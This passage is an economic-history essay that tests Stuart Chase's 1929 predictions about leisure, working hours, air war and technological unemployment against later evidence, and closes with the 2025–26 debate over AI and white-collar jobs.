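Chase's accounting is uneven, because he counts a Sunday drive against the car almost as if it were a chore. Dankert (1933) described the same facts more simply in *Economic Aspects of Mechanical Progress*, writing that people had taken the benefits of machinery partly as goods and partly as a shorter working day. He added that their hours could already have been close to Utopian if they had been content with their grandparents' standard of living. Chase would have replied that advertisers had taught people to want more.

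Housework fits Chase's argument better than he realized. He believed factories had taken over the housewife's tasks and left her bored. But the sociologist Joann Vanek found in 1974 that full-time housewives still spent more than fifty hours a week on housework in the 1960s, about the same as in the 1920s. Washing machines had made each load easier, but families washed clothes more often.

### Middletown and the medieval village

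Chase claimed that Middletown had "not gained an inch" of leisure since the fourteenth century. He relied on the German economist Werner Sombart, who had found hundreds of farming communities with 160 to 180 holidays a year. If that count includes Sundays, it leaves 185 to 205 working days. A Middletown worker who had Sundays, nine legal holidays and a week's vacation off worked about 298 days.

Recent estimates of the medieval working year are mostly higher than Sombart's. Devereaux (2025), in *Collections*, puts it at about 270 days and, assuming ten hours a day, estimates that peasants worked 2,500 to 3,000 hours a year. That is more than the American factory worker of 1929, whose average week of 44 hours comes to 2,200 hours over fifty weeks. With Sombart's number of days and the same ten hours, the villager would have worked 1,850 to 2,050 hours, less than the factory worker, as Chase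 claimed.

The number of days worked a year is hard to establish. According to EconoFact's *Fact Check* (2026), the economic historian Gregory Clark thinks it cannot have been much below 250 in most centuries. Robert Allen and Jacob Weisdorf calculate that a male farmer had to work 300 days to support his family before the Black Death but as few as 150 in the late Middle Ages. Their figures are estimates of the work a family needed, not records of days worked. The Black Death struck in the middle of the century Chase chose, so the number may differ greatly between 1330 and 1390.

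Stephenson (2025), in *Industriousness and precarity*, doubts that most people before the factory age worked even 250 days a year. At St Paul's Cathedral between 1700 and 1710, one team of masons worked about 45 percent fewer days in winter than in summer. This evidence comes from a much later period and a different trade. It also shows that many days off were due to too little light or a lack of work, and Chase refused to count unemployment as leisure.

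Low counts can also come from records that cover only part of people's work. Durham University's *Medieval peasants enjoyed a surprising range of sick, annual and bereavement leave* reports that sick tenants of Ramsey Abbey could take up to a year and a day off. But this leave was from work on the lord's land, and their families still had their own fields to work.

Chase's favorable view of medieval life has some support. Clark and McComb use evidence on diets, heights and housing to argue that medieval people were often richer than the English of 1800. But Indiana in the 1920s was much richer than England in 1800. Chase's claim about leisure was probably wrong, though the evidence is too thin to rule it out.

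### Working hours since 1929

Chase wrote that machines could lift "the curse of Adam" but had not yet done so, and that this would take deliberate social direction. He did not predict that working hours would fall, unlike John Maynard Keynes, who in 1930 forecast a 15-hour week.

The United States came close to trying a shorter working week in April 1933, when the Senate voted 53 to 30 for a bill by Hugo Black of Alabama. The bill would have barred from interstate trade most goods made by people working more than 30 hours a week. Supporters hoped to spread the available work among more people.

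Dankert had attacked their reasoning a month earlier, saying that it assumed a fixed amount of work and that unemployment could be just as bad with a four-hour day as with an eight-hour one. If employers had to pay the same weekly wage for fewer hours, they might buy more machines and hire fewer people. He accepted work-sharing as a temporary measure because it kept more families fed.

Franklin Roosevelt's administration thought the bill too rigid and replaced it with industry codes, many of which set a 40-hour week. The Supreme Court struck the codes down in 1935. The Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 allowed long hours but required many employers to pay time and a half for work beyond 44 hours a week, a threshold that fell to 40 by 1940.

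According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the average factory week fell from 44 hours in 1929 to about 35 in 1934, rose to 45 during the war and settled at around 40 by 1947. In 2025 it was still about 40, but the average for all private employees had fallen to about 34, partly because more people worked part time.

Output per hour in American business is roughly five times what it was in 1947, so about eight hours' work now produces what took forty then. Americans took nearly all of this gain as more goods and services, as one would expect from Chase's account of growing wants. He was also right that better machines would not shorten the working week by themselves.

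### Passive leisure

Chase doubted that people would use extra leisure well. He estimated that Americans spent $21 billion a year on play, nearly a quarter of the national income, and that about half of it went to amusements that needed machines. Pleasure driving alone cost $5 billion. He complained that people had stopped playing and now paid to watch or listen, and he suspected the habit was growing.

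Leisure did grow. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' time-use survey for 2024, Americans aged 15 and over had about five hours of leisure a day and spent about half of it watching television. Socializing took about 35 minutes, and sport and exercise took less. Chase was less accurate about money, since an hour of television costs very little.

Chase gave no good evidence that passive leisure does harm. He inferred from "the faces in the streets" that Americans were unhappy. He also hoped that camping and the national parks would draw people outdoors, and they did. The parks had roughly three million visits in 1929 and more than 330 million in 2024, though the park system also grew a great deal in that time.

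### The two-hour war

Chase's most alarming forecast began with a British air exercise in August 1928. By his account, 75 planes reached London without loss and dropped imaginary bombs on all their targets. If the bombs had held gas, he wrote, they would have killed 3,750,000 people, half the city's population.

Chase thought defense against air attack was hopeless. Armies and ships move along the earth's surface, so defenders can block their path, but planes can come from any direction and at any height, and no number of guns or fighters can fill that much space. A threatened country could only strike back, and two nations could destroy each other within a couple of hours. Chase thought the United States and Russia were too large to be destroyed so quickly. He hoped the horrified survivors would then abolish war.

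Chase gives the total bomb load as 50,000 pounds, but seventy-five planes with 500 pounds each would carry 37,500. The gas he named, diphenyl chloroarsine, was mainly an irritant that armies had used in the First World War to make soldiers pull off their masks.

The Second World War lasted six years. Between September 1940 and May 1941, German bombers dropped more than 18,000 tons of high explosive on London, about 800 times the load in the exercise, and killed roughly 20,000 people there. Radar had undermined Chase's argument about space, because defenders who knew where the bombers were did not have to guard the whole sky. Neither side in Europe dropped gas on the other's cities, partly because each feared retaliation, a threat Chase had expected to make both sides attack.

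He also dismissed submarines, which later sank more than half of the merchant shipping Japan lost. But he was right that aircraft would make battleships obsolete and turn whole cities into targets. In August 1945 a single plane destroyed most of Hiroshima with one bomb. Nuclear missiles, which can cross an ocean in about half an hour and are very hard to stop, later made his two-hour war possible. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and wars have continued.

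### The balance sheet and the dictator

Near the end of the book, Chase lists the effects of machinery, counting ten as good, seventeen as evil and thirteen as mixed. The good ones include longer lives, higher living standards and less cruelty. The worst are mechanized war, the waste of natural resources, and an industrial system so interlocked that a failure in one place could stop everything. He concludes that machinery had so far brought "more misery than happiness." He calls this a personal judgment and gives the items no weights, so a reader who valued longer life more highly could reach the opposite conclusion.

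Some of the entries rely on forecasts that proved wrong. Chase feared that oil might not last at affordable prices until 1940, but American wells produced nearly five times as much oil in 2024 as in 1929.

Chase thought the balance might improve within a generation if countries avoided the worst dangers and adopted functional control, his term for directing machinery toward social needs instead of private profit. To show what this would involve, he imagined that a disaster had led Americans to make the reader a dictator. The dictator works in a New York office building beside a huge glass map, where colored lights mark mines, factories and power lines. He first takes control of natural resources and power stations, because hardly any factory can run without them. He closes inefficient plants, moves their workers to better ones and shortens hours if there are too many workers. If a machine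 displaces people faster than he can relocate them or cut their hours, he stops the machine's oil supply.

That last rule was Chase's remedy for accelerating unemployment, but it would be hard to apply. The jobs might disappear at a competing firm, as Clague noted, and the dictator would then have to work out which machine had caused the loss.

Chase admitted that the reader would fail at the job. Still, he thought that within a generation the country would probably face a crisis so severe that "a practical dictatorship is thrust upon us." The dictatorship might come from a giant business trust, a group of technicians, a workers' revolution, or a strong president with a solid majority in Congress.

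During the Depression, Roosevelt closely resembled the president Chase had described, but the courts overturned some of his main laws, and elections went on as usual. The government came nearest to functional control during the Second World War, when it halted the production of civilian cars and decided who could have steel and rubber. At that time, nearly everyone agreed on what the factories were for. Officials dropped most of these controls soon after the war.

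Chase had higher hopes for the Soviet Union, where he thought the State Planning Commission was starting to work along the lines he had sketched. He believed the Soviets had given up Marxist formulas for the more practical New Economic Policy, which allowed private trade. But by 1929 Joseph Stalin was abandoning that policy. He forced the peasants onto collective farms, and more than five million people died in the famine of 1932–33. Soviet planners built heavy industry very quickly, and in 1930 the government announced that it had ended unemployment. But in 1940 it lengthened the standard working day from seven hours to eight and made it a crime to leave a job without permission.

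Chase assumed that honest and intelligent people would do the planning. His dictator was supposed to hand over power once the system ran smoothly, but only the dictator could decide when that was.

Even an honest planner would have trouble finding out what things cost. The economist Ludwig von Mises argued in 1920 that without market prices for machines and materials, planners cannot tell which method of production is cheapest. Chase had relied on money cost to judge Ford's tractors. His dictator would have to make the same kind of comparison for the whole economy after overriding the markets that set the prices.

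Chase conceded that functional control might slow invention, perhaps from fourteen discoveries a week to seven, and he thought the tradeoff was fair. But the slowdown could have delayed his ideal of shorter hours and more goods by decades. That ideal required output per hour to reach two and a half times its starting level, which takes about 46 years at 2 percent growth a year. If halving the rate of invention also halved growth, it would take about 92 years.

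## Later forecasts that machines would take jobs

Many people after Chase warned that machines would destroy jobs faster than new work appeared. Some may have drawn on *Men and Machines*, but most reached a similar conclusion on their own. In a 1930 essay, for example, John Maynard Keynes wrote that people were learning to save labor faster than they could find new uses for it. He called this technological unemployment, and described it in almost the same terms that Chase had used for accelerating unemployment. But Keynes had been giving versions of the essay as a lecture since 1928, before Chase's book came out.

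The technocrats, who wanted engineers to run the economy, had a documented connection with Chase. They became famous for a few months in the winter of 1932–33 under their leader, Howard Scott. Temple (1944) traced the movement to a group formed in 1919 around the ideas of the economist Thorstein Veblen. Its members included Chase, the economist Wesley Mitchell and the electrical engineer Charles Steinmetz. The group soon broke up, and some of its lesser-known members rejoined Scott in the early 1930s. Because Chase and the technocrats had a common source, the similarity between their plans and those of his imaginary dictator does not prove that they copied the book.

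### Chase's later views

Chase wrote a 25-cent pamphlet about the movement, *Technocracy, an Interpretation* (1933). By then the Depression was changing what he emphasized. Chase (1931), in *Waste and the Machine Age*, treated idleness as one of many forms of waste, along with waste in production, selling and consumption. In *A New Deal* (1932) he called for public works, a managed currency and heavier taxes on incomes and inheritances.

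By the time he published *Idle Money, Idle Men* (1940), Chase had come to blame unemployment on too much saving. According to the *Virginia Quarterly Review*, he argued that factories and workers stay fully employed only if people keep spending and money keeps circulating.

This was a partial revision, since Chase had already given weak purchasing power in 1929 as the last of his three reasons for expecting accelerating unemployment. By 1940 it was at the center of his economics. His imaginary dictator had to decide which machines to stop, but a government could remedy weak purchasing power without making that choice.

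Historians have paid more attention to Chase's place in public debate than to the accuracy of his forecast. Bix (2000), in *Inventing Ourselves Out of Jobs?*, starts her account in 1929 and traces Americans' mixed feelings about technology to the Depression. She titled a chapter "The Economy of a Madhouse," almost certainly quoting Chase, who ended "Jobs" with that phrase. Woirol's history deals mainly with academic economists, and Chase was not one. Robert Westbrook called him the "tribune of the technostructure" in the title of a 1980 article, meaning a spokesman for experts and planners. That description fits Chase's chapter on the dictator better than "Jobs," where he mostly asks questions.

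### Forecasts from 1930 to 2013

Keynes thought technological unemployment would be temporary. He predicted that by 2030 people in rich countries would be four to eight times as well off and would need to work only about 15 hours a week, because their basic needs would be met. American income per head is already about seven times its 1929 level, so he was right about growth, but people still work more than 15 hours a week because their wants kept growing, as Chase had noticed in Middletown.

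The technocrats believed that machines had made the price system unworkable and that it would soon collapse. The Technocrats Magazine (1933) proposed a currency based on units of energy, which machines could supply in abundance. The price system did not collapse. Columbia University, which had housed Scott's researchers, soon expelled them.

Ebert (1933), a sympathizer, went further in *Techno-Crazy That's Capitalism*, noting that the number of industrial research laboratories had grown from 200 to 1,700 in ten years and suggesting that unemployment might grow ninefold in the next ten. Nine times the unemployment of 1933 would have been about 115 million people, more than twice the labor force.

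Writers in these debates often cited gross counts of displaced workers. Dankert describes a Chicago machine that made 40,000 bricks an hour, when a man working by hand had made 450 in eight hours. By that measure, one machine replaced about 700 men. He also lists the seven men casting as much pig iron as sixty, an example Chase had used in 1929. Both writers may have taken it from the same government report, so the shared example is weak evidence that Chase influenced Dankert.

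The fear that machines would take jobs returned whenever work was scarce. According to The New York Review of Books, President Roosevelt said in 1935 that the economy might never reabsorb all the workers machines had displaced.

In March 1964 a group of academics, writers and activists sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum called *The Triple Revolution*. They argued that computers and automatic machines would soon produce almost unlimited goods with less and less labor. Since most families got their income from jobs, they could not buy those goods. Chase had made the same argument about purchasing power, but the group proposed a different remedy, a guaranteed income for everyone.

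Congress set up a commission on automation the same year. It reported in 1966 that technology "eliminates jobs, not work," and it blamed the high unemployment of the preceding years on slow growth in demand. It still recommended public jobs and a minimum income for people who lost out. Unemployment fell from 5.2 percent in 1964 to 3.5 percent in 1969, which was broadly consistent with the commission's explanation. Vietnam War spending contributed to the fall, and the draft took young men out of the labor market.

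In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47 percent of American jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. With the help of machine-learning researchers, they judged by hand whether 70 occupations could be automated, then used a statistical model to estimate the probability for 702 occupations from the skills each one required. They counted jobs as high risk if that probability was above 70 percent.

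Frey and Osborne were measuring exposure, the work that machines might technically be able to do, and said they were not trying to estimate how many jobs would actually disappear. Many readers still took their estimate as a forecast of job losses. American employers had over 20 million more people on their payrolls in 2025 than in 2013. That growth shows that an estimate of exposure is a poor guide to total employment, though it does not refute the estimate. Similarly, Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026) notes that a well-known study classed about a quarter of American jobs as vulnerable to moving abroad, yet most of them were still growing at a healthy rate ten years later.

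### Amodei's warning and the case for absorption

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave numbers and a deadline in his forecast, which Chase had never done for the whole economy. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), he said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years, or by May 2030 at the latest. Axios wrote that companies would first stop advertising jobs, then stop replacing people who left, and finally replace their staff with AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own.

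Amodei's position has since shifted several times, according to *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026). In January 2026 Amodei called AI a "general labor substitute for humans." In May he was more hopeful, saying that if AI automated 90 percent of a job, people would focus on the other 10 percent and become about ten times as productive. In June he said that lasting job losses might be an intrinsic property of the technology.

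Chase's arithmetic of saved labor helps test the hopeful version. If all workers become ten times as productive and work the same hours, customers must buy ten times as much for all of them to keep their jobs. That much growth is conceivable for software, since companies have many uses for programs they cannot now afford, but harder to imagine for tax returns.

Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, disagrees with Amodei about the near future. In July 2026 he wrote that AI had not significantly affected the American labor market and that he did not expect it to raise unemployment noticeably within a year. Workers whose tasks people often automate with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had not fared worse in unemployment than other workers. He attributed this to AI's uneven abilities. Claude does not handle every task in any occupation the Labor Department describes, and complicated work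 still needs people to direct it and catch mistakes.

Other economists argue from history that new kinds of work will absorb displaced workers. David Autor and colleagues found that about 60 percent of American workers in 2018 were in occupations that had not existed in 1940. This is much better evidence than Chase had when he tried to guess how many people the new trades could employ. But it comes from a period when new occupations needed people, and Amodei doubts that future ones will.

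### Employment evidence in late 2026

American unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, down from 4.5 percent a year earlier (Carbonaro 2026, *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027*). That is far below the range Amodei forecast, although the period his forecast covers has more than three years left.

The low unemployment rate is weaker evidence of new jobs than it seems. Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that the number of unemployed people fell by 0.9 million over the year, but the labor force shrank by about 1 million. The number of people with jobs therefore hardly changed. Bill Adams, a bank economist quoted by Carbonaro, says an aging workforce and lower immigration are holding down the supply of labor.

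A study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US found that white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while other employment had grown by 4.4 million (described in Irwin and Brown, *1m+ missing jobs*, 2026). The study also estimates that the country has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if the 2005–19 trend had continued. Most of this shortfall comes from reduced hiring rather than layoffs.

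The 1.5 million figure resembles Jerome's "constructive displacement" because it includes jobs that would have existed under different conditions. It depends heavily on the choice of trend, and the researchers acknowledge that high interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap.

The most detailed evidence comes from Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026), which used payroll records covering millions of workers up to June 2026. It found no widespread job loss, but employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI was 19 percent below where it would have been if it had kept pace with that of young people in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. The losses were concentrated in occupations where AI mostly replaces human tasks, and came mainly from reduced hiring.

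The gap remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology companies or allow for interest rates and remote work. But it shrinks when they allow for education, and some of it began before generative AI. National surveys also show a smaller gap than the payroll records. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore treat their results as an early warning, not as proof that AI caused the decline.

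Studies of recent graduates seem to conflict. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, finds that employment just after college fell by 5 percentage points among graduates in the majors most exposed to AI, and that their earnings fell by 13 percent. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) finds no significant rise in unemployment among recent graduates in the summer of 2026, even counting people who wanted a job but were not actively looking for one.

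Both findings could be true, because the Census Bureau paper concerns the most exposed majors, while Fairlie and Wu's main results cover graduates as a whole. A graduate who wanted to be an analyst but takes a job in a shop has lost income but is not unemployed. The Census paper attributes part of the fall in earnings to such moves into lower-paying sectors. Many of Lubin's discharged workers and AT&T's telephone operators also ended up in lower-paying work.

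Broader measures show little change. *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* (Brookings, October 2025), by Yale researchers, found that the mix of occupations had been broadly stable since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. A year later the researchers' analysis still showed no clear link between AI and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). In a survey of 1,250 American workers described in SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026), about 3 percent said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, and about 6 percent said they had found a kind of job that did not exist before AI. But such surveys miss people whom a company would have hired without AI, because they cannot know about the job they did not get.

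### How the AI forecasts compare with Chase's

Chase's rule about tractors also applies to AI. Amodei's warning that half of entry-level office jobs could disappear concerns jobs lost, not the net change, so it is a poor guide to unemployment until the work that AI creates is subtracted. Rainey notes that heavy investment in AI already helped manufacturers add jobs in November 2026. Building data centers takes many more people than running them, though, so part of this gain could disappear when construction slows.

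Health care is now the closest equivalent of Chase's "blotting paper" trades. It added about 30,000 jobs a month in the year before November 2026, and 17,000 that month. Nobody knows how much longer it can keep growing, just as Chase didn't know how long hotels and garages could. Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents, has proposed using the revenue from AI's productivity gains to create more jobs in caregiving, education and public services. His plan would make finding work for displaced workers partly a political choice, much as public works did in the 1930s.

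Chase's question about who can buy the output has become more pressing. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) describes several possible economies for 2030 that Anthropic's economists modeled. In the most extreme scenario, the economy is 32 percent larger, unemployment is nearly 12 percent, and workers' share of income falls from 60 to 45 percent. Workers as a group would then earn about as much as before (1.32 × 45 = 59.4, compared with 60), while the income of investors and other owners would rise by about 80 percent.

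The owners, or a government that taxed them, would therefore have to buy nearly all the additional output. The model leaves out business cycles, so it cannot show what would happen if owners saved too much of the money. Anthropic's economists assign no probability to the scenario.

Amodei has suggested a tax of perhaps 3 percent on AI companies' revenue, which Axios said could raise trillions of dollars. To raise even $1 trillion in a year, the companies would need sales of about $33 trillion, roughly the size of the American economy.

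AI could also spread faster than the machines Chase described. A company can give its staff an AI model without building a factory, whereas AT&T took decades to replace its switchboards. But for Amodei's forecast to come true, AI would have to displace workers extraordinarily fast. With today's labor force, unemployment of 10 percent would mean about 10 million more people out of work. If each displaced worker needed a year to find another job, AI would have to displace about 10 million people every year to keep unemployment at that level. To keep it at 20 percent, AI would have to displace nearly 28 million a year.

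The biggest difference from 1929 is the work machines can do. Chase expected automatic machinery to leave design, repair and supervision to people. Even in 2013, Frey and Osborne gave software developers' jobs only about a 4 percent chance of being automated, because they thought creative work was hard for computers. AI now does much software and research work. EconoTimes reports that Jason Furman, a former chairman of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, estimates that about ten people using AI could do much of the council's analysis.

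So far, supervision has mostly stayed with people, as Chase expected. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment was steady or rising where AI mainly helps workers, especially experienced ones. But people usually learn to supervise by doing the routine work first, and companies are hiring fewer beginners to do that work.

Earlier machines left other jobs for the workers they displaced. When AT&T stopped hiring operators, young women found clerical and service jobs that switching equipment could not do. If AI learns new tasks as quickly as people do, new industries could grow without hiring many people. Economists reply that as long as computing power is scarce, companies will use it where it helps most and hire people for the rest. Their argument is a reason to expect work, but not good wages, and in January 2026 Amodei warned of a lasting underclass of people who are unemployed or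 very badly paid. The fact that displaced workers found jobs in the past is evidence that economies can create new work on a huge scale when people spend enough. It doesn't prove that they will do so again, because no earlier machine could do so much of the mental work that displaced people moved into.
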